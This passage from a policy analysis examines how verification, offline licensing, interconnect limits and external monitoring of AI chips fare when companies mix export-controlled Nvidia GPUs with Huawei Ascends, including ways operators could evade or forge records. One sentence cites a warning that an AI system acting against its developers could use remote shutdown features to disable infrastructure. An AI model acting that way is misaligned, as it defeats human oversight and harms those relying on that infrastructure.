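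The position of the equipped chips in the pipeline also matters. If they held only the middle layers, they would handle no text, only activations from one side and gradients from the other. O'Gara and colleagues list how to verify a dataset that only some of the GPUs touch as an open research question.

### Inference split into prefill and decode

Split inference is easier to certify in one respect. The group of prefill chips and the group of decode chips normally each hold the whole model, so equipped chips in either group could sign a hash of all the weights.

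According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei designed the Ascend 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. A company might use 950PRs to read prompts and H200s, which have fast memory, to generate the answers. The H200s could certify the model and the answer but not the prompt, because they receive only the KV cache. If the company swapped the chips' roles, the H200s could certify the model and the prompt but not the answer, since the Ascends might be running an altered version of the model.

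Neither arrangement provides the certificate that Ansari defines for inference, which links each output to its input, the model's weights and the protected environment in which the model ran. Ansari found no vendor that sells such certificates, even for unsplit jobs. The closest products are signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to parts of their models' reasoning, which don't cover the whole process.

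The Verifier can check the prompt if the company discloses a sample of prompts. Equipped decode chips have the full model, so they can recompute the KV cache from the sample and compare it with the one they received. The match would only be approximate, because different makers' chips round numbers differently.

### Why partial records can't limit the size of a job

The argument has four premises:

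1. A chip can record only its own computation and the data that passes through it.
2. Data from another chip doesn't reveal how much computation went into it.
3. The other chips provide no records that the Verifier can trust.
4. The Verifier has no other way to find out how much work the other chips did.

If all four are true, the records are compatible with a job of any size above the part they cover.

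The training example supports the premise about incoming data. If the domestic chips had held 200 layers instead of 64, the job would have taken about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the actual total. The equipped chips would still have done 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same text and exchanged the same 330 petabytes each way. Only the values of the gradients would have been different, and the Verifier can't tell which values are right without the later layers. If the company handed over those layers, the Verifier could repeat a sample of the computation to check the values.

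The argument fails if the Verifier has a reliable count of the domestic chips. At full speed, 4,000 chips like those in the example could do at most 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days. The whole job could then be no larger than 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit is twice the true figure, but it would rule out a job of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What partial records can still do

Partial records prove a minimum amount of computation. In the example, the Verifier can be sure that the company did at least 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. If the company had declared that the equipped chips were only running a chatbot, a certificate would show that the declaration was false.

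The minimum is less useful for enforcing a threshold. If equipped chips do a third of the work, a job has to reach 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before their records alone show that it has passed 10²⁵. If they do a tenth, the job has to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The company chooses the split, though moving more of the job to domestic chips leaves fewer of them for other work. The minimum is most informative when foreign chips do most of a job, which currently seems more common in training than in inference.

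Logs could also show that other chips are involved. In the example, the equipped chips take in about 80 terabytes of text and send out 330 petabytes of activations, around 4,000 times as much. The ratio for an ordinary chatbot is far lower. But the outgoing traffic averages only about 33 megabytes a second per chip over 2,000 chips and 58 days, less than a thousandth of what a 400-gigabit network card can carry. This traffic could easily go unnoticed in a log that only totals each chip's traffic, so the log has to record where the data goes.

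Other ways of dividing the job leave less traffic for the equipped chips to record. With DiLoCo, if the two groups synchronized every 100 steps, with 8 million tokens per step, the equipped chips would send only about 5 petabytes. But their records would be more useful in another way, because each group trains the full model and the Verifier could test the equipped group's copy. The company could still train that copy further on domestic chips.

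Splitting a job by task leaves the least evidence. If domestic chips generate the training text, a certificate from the chips with built-in controls could identify every word of that text without showing how much computation was used to generate it.

Baker and colleagues propose a more direct remedy for clusters that mix compliant and non-compliant chips. Each compliant chip would check for a certificate, signed by the Verifier, proving that the others in its cluster run the same recording software. Alternatively, the cluster's main processor could list every chip in the certificate, which would reveal any unauthorized one. Encryption, repeated challenges or security cameras could then confirm that the connections had not changed.

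For a pipeline of H200s and Ascends, this remedy would work if the H200s could identify the chips at the other end. That may be hard, because O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them, and those devices might pass the data on to others. They also list secure identification of different kinds of devices as an open problem.

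If the check did work, the H200s would either block jobs shared with Ascends or report them. The company would then have to keep the two groups apart or persuade the Verifier to accept the Ascends' records. The check would not affect jobs run entirely on domestic chips or files that people carry from one cluster to another.

### Security features on Chinese chips

Huawei, which supplies most of China's domestic AI computing power, now makes chips with the features needed for trustworthy records. The premise that domestic chips provide no such records is still often simplified to a claim that they lack those features.

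*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) presents a confidential-computing design for Ascend chips. The team, from Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zurich, demonstrated it on an early model, the Ascend 910A, with modified firmware. The design includes attestation of individual tasks, which is closer to a workload certificate than a check of the software at startup is. Huawei, as the manufacturer, signs the firmware.

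By September 2025, Huawei was presenting many of these features as part of its products. In a security white paper, Huawei (2025) said that Ascend chips have secure boot, remote attestation and a protected environment that hides a customer's model and data from the machine's operator. The chip can produce a signed report of its identity and security status. Huawei also said that its assistant, Celia, runs models in this protected environment.

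The white paper describes something similar to Baker and colleagues' partner check. Unisec, Huawei's system for encrypted communication, puts chips into trusted groups and admits only those whose software has passed a check. A similar check could in principle support certificates for a whole Ascend cluster, but the paper lists cluster-level confidential computing as a future plan.

Huawei's release notes suggest that the shipped versions are still limited:

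- Version 25.3.0 of its confidential-computing software added support for a single Ascend 310P, a small inference chip, in Huawei's description.
- Version 26.0.RC1 lets protected containers (packaged programs) run inference on a single Ascend card, according to Huawei.
- A newer kit for the Kunpeng 950, a Huawei server processor, offers attestation and can bring attached devices into a protected environment, Huawei says.

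Nvidia's Vera Rubin protects 72 GPUs as one unit, so Huawei appears to be well behind in protecting large jobs. A certificate for one Ascend card would be little use for a training run on thousands of cards.

Huawei can also protect jobs on other makers' chips. Its documentation index, *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing*, includes a guide to running inference on an MX C500, apparently a GPU from the Chinese firm MetaX. The white paper describes how to protect a job even when the accelerator has no confidential computing of its own. The main processor controls the link to the accelerator and keeps other programs out. This protects the customer's data, but an accelerator without its own key can't sign a record of what it computed.

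Using any of these features to report on a data center's operator to a foreign government would require new software and Huawei's cooperation. Older chips would still be a problem. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that they would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none, even if new chips carried strong ones.

### Why the Verifier has to trust the keys

A security feature helps the Verifier only if nobody working for the Prover can use it to sign false records. According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, the company's Kunpeng processors check their firmware using root keys permanently programmed into the hardware. Whoever holds the matching signing key decides which firmware the processors will accept.

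Suppose the US government is the Verifier and relies on logs from Ascend chips. Huawei could sign a version of the firmware that leaves half of each chip's operations out of the log. The chip would start normally because the signature is genuine. It would pass attestation because Huawei also supplies the reference values for that check. The chip would then sign the false log with its real private key, and the US government would see a valid signature.

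Baker and colleagues describe other problems with a chip designer that the Verifier doesn't trust. The designer might build in a back door or keep copies of the chips' keys. It might also understate a chip's speed, so that even an accurate count of chip-hours would give too low a figure for the operations performed.

To remedy this, the Verifier could take over firmware approval, with the designer's old signing key revoked, and the Prover and Verifier could create the reference values together. They would also need to confirm that the chips match an agreed design. That would take an international agreement, since Washington cannot impose it on Huawei through export rules. China would want similar assurances about Nvidia's keys before relying on records from American chips.

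### The security record of on-chip features

Trusted keys are useful only if they stay secret, and existing products have a poor record of protecting them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certification, so the certifications Huawei cites for parts of the Ascend's startup software do not guarantee that those parts are secure.

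In October 2025, researchers announced that they had extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers could also use such keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU confidential computing, which relies partly on the main processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple. A valid signature on a usage record therefore doesn't always prove that the protected program ran.

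Some products have become more secure. Breaking the iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with outdated software. AI chips may be harder to secure, because their makers compete on speed and release dates, and many hardware flaws cannot be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore suggest also using separate monitoring devices, which governments could add to existing chips and replace more cheaply.

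The owner of a mixed fleet often does not need to break these protections, because the records already leave out work done on domestic chips. Forging records would be worthwhile mainly to hide work done on the foreign chips. If the forgery succeeded, the Verifier could no longer use the partial records to establish even a minimum amount of work.

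## Licences and connection limits when other chips can take over the work

Licences and connection limits restrict what a chip can do, unlike location checks and usage records. Neither control affects a domestic chip, so the effect on a mixed fleet depends on how much of the work its domestic chips can take over.

### How offline licensing works

Under offline licensing, an AI chip works fully only while it holds a signed, expiring licence from a regulator. The chip doesn't need a constant connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues) both proposed this in January 2024.

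The RAND version has three parts: a licence, a meter and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a simple way to combine them:

1. The regulator issues a licence, which is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The regulator signs the file with its private key.
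2. When the chip starts, or when its last allowance runs out, it looks for an unused licence. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, checks that the licence names this chip, and rejects any serial number that isn't higher than the last one it used.
3. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner can't easily alter, and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
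5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. It would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

Clock cycles measure running time, so this kind of licence treats training and inference alike. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, list other things a chip could meter, such as arithmetic operations or memory traffic. They also describe milder responses than a full stop, such as slowing only the chip's memory transfers when a licence expires. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock only by buying a licence.

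A regulator can stop a licensed chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that somebody has shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggled GPU in Shenzhen can keep working beside Huawei Ascends without responding to location checks, but a GPU that needs a licence would stop when its allowance ran out.

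### Which chips could carry a licence lock

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 already has the most important security features for this, and the H200 belongs to the same generation. The manufacturer could load the firmware onto new chips and block them from running older versions.

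Chips that companies have already bought are harder to update, because their owners would have to install the update. Petrie suggests making it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. This might persuade a cloud company in Malaysia that wants more Nvidia chips, but it would give the owner of smuggled chips no reason to comply. Most of the foreign chips now in China would therefore not be equipped for licensing.

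Firmware alone is also vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block starts with an allowance of zero, generates a random number, and enables its circuitry only after it receives a licence signed for that number. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area, but they have to be built into the chip from the start.

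*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. The processor would block the chip unless the owner installed firmware updates regularly, such as every three months. Several parties would have to sign each update, so no single government could impose new rules. Owners could also have a permanent right to return to a minimal set of rules, such as a cap on cluster size. That right would ease buyers' fear of a remote shutdown, but it would also prevent the regulator from shutting the chip down completely.

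### Compliance-locked chips

A licence could also depend on the work the chip has done. Baker and colleagues describe "compliance-locked" chips, which block forbidden jobs. One way to build them is to combine offline licensing with workload certificates. The chip sends the Verifier signed records of its work, and the Verifier renews the licence only if the records comply with the rules.

Licences would be useful for jobs that equipped and domestic chips share. Certificates from the equipped chips can't show how large such a job is, but the Verifier could refuse to renew those chips' licences until the company either disclosed the domestic chips' part of the work or kept the two groups apart.

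Baker and colleagues also suggest a version that gives the Verifier information but no veto. A few of the Prover's own chips would approve the licences, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with them. The Verifier would learn of every equipped chip that requested a licence, even one in a hidden data center. Domestic chips would never need licences, so the Verifier would learn nothing about how many there were.

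### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues' other proposal is to limit connections between chips. In a "fixed set", the chips in a small group, or pod, can exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with outside devices. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips check for unauthorized changes, such as an added chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they detect one. A more flexible version gives each chip a cryptographic identity and caps the number of other chips it can exchange data with. Only an authorized party, such as a regulator, can raise the cap.

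A domestic chip would be outside the pod, so it would get the same slow connection as any other outside device, including an H200 in another pod. The H200s wouldn't need to identify the outside device. That avoids a problem with usage records, which may be unable to identify the chip at the other end of a link.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested how slow the outside connection could be, using two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Answering text prompts averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would allow all the inference they tried but make ordinary training impractically slow.

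A limit like that would rule out a pipeline between H200s and Ascends. In the 100-billion-parameter model that Tang and colleagues trained, passing one token across a pipeline boundary means sending about 16 kilobytes of data. A pod of 72 H200s running at 40 percent of full speed could compute the first third of the layers for about 144,000 tokens a second, but the limit would let it pass on only 61 tokens a second.

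Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo need far less traffic, but for the same model, each exchange of weight changes is still 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send at 1 megabyte a second. The pod could do 500 training steps of a million tokens each in under three hours. If it had to wait for each exchange to finish, it would need to train for about 9,600 steps between exchanges to spend even half its time training. Copies of the model that train separately for that long are harder to combine.

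Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo on a model with 8 billion parameters. Synchronizing every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which their monitor easily detected.

The test is encouraging but small, and its monitoring software ran on the Prover's own machines, so a dishonest Prover could falsify the reports. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference and may need much less traffic between pods than ordinary training. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that a few compromised chips could act as a bridge and pass combined gradients between pods. But an owner trying to get around licensing would have to break the lock on every chip it wanted to use. O'Gara and colleagues also expect better low-communication training to weaken connection limits much more than it weakens licensing.

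A fixed set doesn't stop an operator from giving the two kinds of chips separate tasks. The operator could train a model on a cluster of Ascends, carry the weights on a drive to the H200 pods, and serve customers from there. Even ordinary inference requires an exception to the limit, because the operator has to load the model first. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server the Verifier trusts could check the weights before passing them on.

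A legal rule could treat all makers' chips alike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together. H200s and Ascends that shared a pipeline would count as one cluster. But the Ascends would have nothing built in to enforce the rule, so somebody would have to inspect them.

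### A fleet of 50,000 chips

Suppose a company has 20,000 equipped chips and 30,000 domestic ones. Each equipped chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, about what an H200 delivers at 40 percent of full speed. Call this one unit. Each domestic chip does 0.4 units. The company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Chips used | Units | FLOP per second | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 equipped | 20,000 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 145 days |
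| 30,000 domestic | 12,000 | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 241 days |
| All 50,000 | 32,000 | 1.28 × 10¹⁹ | 90 days |

If the equipped chips have no licences when the job starts, it takes 241 days instead of 90, or 2.67 times as long. In general, the job takes 1/(1 − *e*) times as long, where *e* is the equipped chips' share of the computing power. Here *e* is 20,000/32,000, or 62.5 percent, although the equipped chips are only 40 percent of the fleet by number.

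The effect shrinks quickly as the company adds domestic chips:

| Domestic chips | *e* | Time on the whole fleet | Time without licences | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83% | 121 days | 723 days | 6 |
| 30,000 | 62.5% | 90 days | 241 days | 2.67 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 72 days | 145 days | 2 |
| 100,000 | 33% | 48 days | 72 days | 1.5 |
| 200,000 | 20% | 29 days | 36 days | 1.25 |

With 10,000 domestic chips, withdrawing the licences delays the job by 20 months. With 200,000, it delays the job by a week.

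The delay also depends on when the licences run out. If they run out halfway through the 90-day job, only the second half slows down, and the company finishes after about 166 days. If the chips need an update only every three months, the whole job might fit between two updates. Petrie warns that owners could also save up unused licences. With a 30-day stock, the company would finish in 191 days instead of 241. Petrie proposes that the regulator require signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones.

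A connection limit would also keep the equipped chips out of this training run, but they could still do other work. Suppose that if the equipped chips stop completely, 12,000 of the domestic chips have to run a chatbot. Only 18,000 domestic chips are then left to train the model, and the job takes about 400 days. If the equipped chips are instead confined to pods, they can run the chatbot while all 30,000 domestic chips train the model, which takes 241 days. Such a limit would reverse the apparent pattern in China, where developers prefer foreign chips for training and use more domestic ones for inference.

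### What the formula leaves out

Some omissions make licences look more powerful than they are:

- Splitting losses: the 90-day figure assumes that mixing chips costs nothing. If the mixed cluster achieved only 80 percent of its combined speed, the job would take 113 days with licences, and withdrawing them would multiply the time by 2.13. A company that avoided the trouble of mixing and planned to use only its equipped chips would go from 145 days to 241, a factor of 1.67.
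- Extra domestic chips: borrowing another 20,000 from less urgent work would cut the 241 days to 145. If the company instead received 5,000 new domestic chips a month, it would finish in about 165 days.

Others make licences look weaker:

- Memory: the formula counts only rated speed, and domestic chips with too little memory for their share of the model would run more slowly than that.
- Software: a company that has always trained on Nvidia chips may need months to move its code to Ascends. This cost falls mostly on the first job, so a company that expected to lose its licences could do the work in advance.
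- Reliability: the job takes 4.5 million chip-days on the whole fleet and 7.2 million on domestic chips alone. Even if both kinds fail equally often, the domestic run would suffer 60 percent more failures.

It is hard to say which set of omissions matters more. The software problem could easily outweigh the rest for a company that has never trained on domestic chips. But the formula probably overstates the delay for a company like Meituan, which says it has already trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

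### Whether delay counts as constraint

A delay of 151 days, about five months, could be a success if people use the time to prepare. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to hold back a given amount of computing power indefinitely, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to understand the newest AI capabilities and use them for defense before they spread.

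In Petrie's example of when time might matter, a leading laboratory discovers that a common way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop bioweapons. Stopping equipped chips worldwide would give other developers time to hear the laboratory's warning and change their methods. But a company that ignored the warning would still finish its model on domestic chips.

In a race between developers, even a modest loss of computing power matters. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. At fourfold a year, losing a factor of 2.67 sets a developer back by about eight and a half months, which is still far from a ban. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a 100-fold slowdown as an example of one that would make training prohibitively slow. Licences could achieve that only if the equipped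 chips supplied 99 percent of the fleet's computing power.

A delay is most like a ban for the largest training runs. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take nine months on the whole fleet but two years on the domestic chips alone, and by then better chips and methods might have made the model obsolete.

Many smaller jobs could run on the domestic chips alone. Those chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 24 days, so licences on the other chips would be a poor way to enforce it. They could do 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half days, which might be enough training for a dangerous capability if the developer compensates with more computation during inference, as in the example from Ansari's *Beyond Training*. The domestic chips could also run or adapt a model the company had trained elsewhere.

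To stop such jobs, governments would need some control over the domestic chips too. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat cutting power to a whole monitored facility as the last resort. A power cut would work on any maker's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open whether an agreement should ban certain clusters of unequipped chips or only require extra oversight.

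### Licensing as leverage

A government decides on an ordinary export licence once, before the sale, but offline licensing lets it decide again at every renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this as a "pause button" that governments could use after the chips are in service.

That power could make governments more willing to allow sales. The RAND report looked for technical features that might exempt chips from export controls. CNAS (2024) later recommended that the Commerce Department define security features that would protect chips from new export restrictions. A Chinese company might accept licensing if that were a condition of getting better chips.

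Losing the licences would also take away 62.5 percent of the example company's computing power for all its work, not only for one training run. A government could therefore make renewal conditional on the company letting inspectors into its domestic clusters, so the control on foreign chips would give the government some influence over the domestic ones. The company has reason to agree as long as the equipped chips are worth more to it than the secrecy it gives up.

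But a company that loses its licences is only back where it would have been if it had never bought the equipped chips. Without them, the job would have taken 241 days from the start. The sale leaves the company worse off only if it bought fewer domestic chips, or neglected the software for them, because it expected to keep the foreign ones. The leverage comes from the company's reliance on the foreign chips, and a careful buyer will try to avoid relying on them.

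*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that malicious people, or an AI system acting against its developers' intentions, could use a remote shutdown feature to disable computing infrastructure. It concludes that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. A government that followed this advice could not use licences as a routine bargaining tool.

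### Licensing as a wasting asset

Licences and connection limits give less leverage as domestic chips improve and multiply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes both controls for a group of states that produces all of the latest AI chips. If a country outside the group can make good enough chips, its companies can get around both. Baker and colleagues similarly note that compliance-locked chips give assurance only after the Verifier has found the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters.

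The United States also starts with a low share of equipped chips. China had about 1.8 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, none of them known to carry a licence lock. US policy might allow almost a million H200s into the country. If they all arrived and needed licences, they would supply about 35 percent of China's total AI computing power, and withdrawing the licences would make a job that used the whole national fleet take only about 1.5 times as long. A company that relied heavily on H200s would be slowed much more, unless others lent it domestic chips.

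Ansari cites an estimate that built-in features would come into widespread use between about 2032 and 2034 if work began now. That is close to the end of the period in which Ansari expects chipmaking to remain concentrated. Firmware licensing would be faster to introduce but easier to break. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms keeps growing in the meantime.

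Selling more chips doesn't seem to stop the decline. The Institute for Security and Technology judges that H200 sales help Chinese firms train leading models in the short term but don't change China's push to make its own chips. To keep *e* at 62.5 percent, the company in the example would have to buy two equipped chips for every three domestic ones it added, and more as the domestic chips got faster. The US and Chinese governments would both have to allow those sales, and in 2026 China let in far fewer H200s than the US was willing to license.

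## Accounting for every chip with external sensors and repeated computation

A Verifier who can't trust the keys inside domestic chips can still measure those chips from outside. Power meters and devices on network cables work without a signature from the chip, so inspectors could fit them to a Huawei Ascend as well as to an H200. Baker and colleagues combine such devices with repeated computation. The company declares what its chips have done, and the Verifier re-runs random parts of that work and uses the devices to help check whether the chips also did undeclared work.

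Both sides have to trust the equipment. A company will worry about hidden spying functions, so Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both parties vet in advance. The company could scan the devices, take apart a random few and keep all of them off the internet. The Verifier could put them in cases that would reveal tampering. The repeated computation would run in a "trusted cluster", a small data center where the Verifier supplies and operates the chips while the company controls the building and everything that leaves it.

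### How much work could stay hidden

In compute accounting, the Verifier compares everything the chips could have done with the declared work it has confirmed. Some fraction of each chip type's capacity remains unexplained, and the total is a sum over the types:

unexplained capacity = C₁ × u₁ + C₂ × u₂ + …

C is the combined capacity of all chips of one type, and u is the fraction of it that the Verifier can't account for.

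The fleet of 50,000 chips has 20,000 units of equipped capacity and 12,000 units of domestic capacity. If monitoring leaves 5 percent of the equipped capacity and 10 percent of the domestic capacity unexplained, the total unexplained capacity is 20,000 × 0.05 + 12,000 × 0.10 = 2,200 units. Each unit is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, so a hidden job could run at up to 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that rate, it would need about 1,315 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

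| Equipped capacity unexplained | Domestic capacity unexplained | Units | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2,200 | 132 days | 1,315 days |
| 5% | 100% (no monitoring) | 13,000 | 22 days | 223 days |
| 0% | 100% (no monitoring) | 12,000 | 24 days | 241 days |
| 5% | 10%, with 200,000 domestic chips | 9,000 | 32 days | 322 days |

If nobody monitors the domestic chips, even perfect monitoring of the equipped ones adds only 18 days. The 223-day figure also assumes that the Verifier knows the number of domestic chips. Every 1,000 uncounted domestic chips add another 400 units, and the formula does not cover chips in an undeclared cluster.

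The last row shows the effect of a larger domestic fleet. To keep the total at 2,200 units with 200,000 domestic chips, the Verifier could leave only 1.5 percent of those chips' capacity unexplained.

A hidden job might not be able to use all the unexplained capacity, because training in spare moments on 50,000 busy chips would be awkward. But if the Verifier only had totals for the whole site, the company could completely free 1,000 equipped chips and 3,000 domestic ones, which would provide the same 2,200 units and be much easier to train on. Meters on individual servers would make it harder to set chips aside this way.

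Baker and colleagues think external devices are best suited to a period when a small amount of undeclared computing does little harm. The 2,200 units could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days, so the method would become less useful if jobs of that size became dangerous.

### Network taps

A network tap is a separate device that records a sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues outline how a Verifier could use taps to check a declared job:

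1. Inspectors attach taps to the links of every server, or of every chip if they can.
2. The taps record random samples of the data going in and out, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to compute.
3. On trusted chips, the Verifier re-runs some of the kernels to confirm that their instructions do what the company says they do.
4. The Verifier checks that the recorded kernels and data fit the declared job and no other.

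The fourth step is unsolved. The Verifier could use the declared code to work out what the traffic should contain, or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic. In a mixed fleet, it would have to do this for each maker's kernels, which have their own compiler and instruction set.

Recording everything is infeasible because the traffic through one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The fastest links are also the hardest to tap. NVLink, which carries terabytes a second, is proprietary, and a chip's memory is in the same package as its processor. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second, and their designs are more open.

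That suits a pipeline between different makers' chips, since data usually passes between them over a standard network. In the earlier 96-layer example, the equipped chips computed the first 32 layers, and their own records couldn't show where the returning gradients came from. Taps between the servers could sample both the activations and the gradients. If the company disclosed the later layers as they were at that step, the Verifier could recompute the gradients for one 4,096-token sequence in about four seconds on an H200.

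Taps between racks would miss a job that stayed inside one rack. This matters little for large jobs, because a rack of 72 chips as fast as H200s would need more than a year to do 10²⁴ FLOP.

Encryption is a more awkward problem because a tap on an encrypted link records nothing useful unless the Verifier's analysis chips can get the key. Confidential computing would make on-chip records more trustworthy, but it can interfere with the taps. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing keys only to analysis chips that the company supervises, or switching confidential computing off during normal operation.

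### A gateway around the whole data center

Taps at the edge of a data center avoid most of the differences between chip makers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for every data link between the building and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. Later the Verifier picks some of the hashes, and the company has to send the original data behind them to a secure facility that re-runs the work.

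The gateway also has to stop the company from hiding messages in the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each data packet that a sender can choose freely, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it, so neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

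One such system would cover both H200s and Ascends. It is meant to keep the results of hidden work from leaving, but it would not stop a hidden training run. It relies on guards and inspections to stop anyone from carrying a drive out or installing another connection.

### Re-running random parts of a job

The Verifier repeats some of the company's declared work to test whether the company did it. For training, the company saves the model's weights at regular intervals. The Verifier picks two neighboring saves at random, repeats the training between them on trusted chips, and checks that the result is about the same as the later save. For inference, the Verifier recomputes a random sample of the model's answers.

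Re-running a small random sample of a training job can be enough to detect faked segments. Suppose the company in the 96-layer example saves its 100-billion-parameter model every 100 steps, with 8 million tokens in each step. Training on 20 trillion tokens is then divided into 25,000 segments, each running from one save to the next. If the company faked 5 percent of them, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one fake. Re-running one segment takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so all 60 would take about 20,000 chip-hours on H200s, or 0.24 percent of the original job. The saved weights from the whole job would fill about 5 petabytes.

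The calculation assumes that the Verifier recognizes a fake when it re-runs one. A company could submit "training" code that copies finished weights out of the data instead of computing them, or join records from separate runs and present them as one. To make such fakes harder, Baker and colleagues suggest that the company start from verifiably random weights and read the training data in a random order, and that the Verifier check whether the model remembers its most recent data especially well. Few people have tested these defenses. A random order is also impossible in much reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data as it learns.

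Compute accounting also gives the company a reason to exaggerate how much work the declared job took. It could declare code full of unnecessary calculations, skip them, and use the time for a hidden job. Baker and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of exaggeration to counter.

### When honest results differ

Chips from different makers order and round their arithmetic differently, so honest work may not reproduce exactly. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so adding 1 twice leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Such errors build up over a long calculation. For this reason, Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Hawkeye* that an auditor can't simply compare two sets of outputs.

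This happens between chips from the same maker too. *EigenAI* (2026) points to small differences between the A100 and the H100, and concludes that exactly repeatable inference requires a single chip architecture. In a mixed fleet, the Verifier could apply that rule to each part of a job, re-running the H200s' part on H200s and the Ascends' part on Ascends. It would then need Ascends in its trusted cluster, and those might contain back doors. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding such chips with trusted processors and network equipment, and comparing their results with those of other makers' chips on suitable test cases.

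A company could also remove the differences. Integer arithmetic gives the same answer in any order, so the company could convert a finished model's weights to integers and record its random seeds and how requests were grouped. Baker and colleagues think this would make inference exactly repeatable on different makers' chips if both sides also use the same rules for division and overflow. Training is harder to convert to integer arithmetic.

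The Verifier could also imitate one chip's rounding on another. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees warned in 2025 that emulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using the real one. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) has since shown that software can reproduce language-model inference bit for bit for several types of Nvidia GPU without identical hardware. The rounding errors are then evidence of which hardware and software ran the model. If someone extended the method to Ascends, it could expose a company with a mixed fleet that ran a job on Ascends but declared that it used H200s.

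If exact matching is impossible, the Verifier has to accept small differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, expect statistical checks to remain necessary wherever companies use several types of GPU and several versions of the software. But a company could exploit any difference the Verifier tolerates to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from earlier tests on one model that a tolerant check leaves a company about 0.1 bits of free choice per token of an answer, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17 bits without a check. The check in those tests wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 honestly generated tokens.

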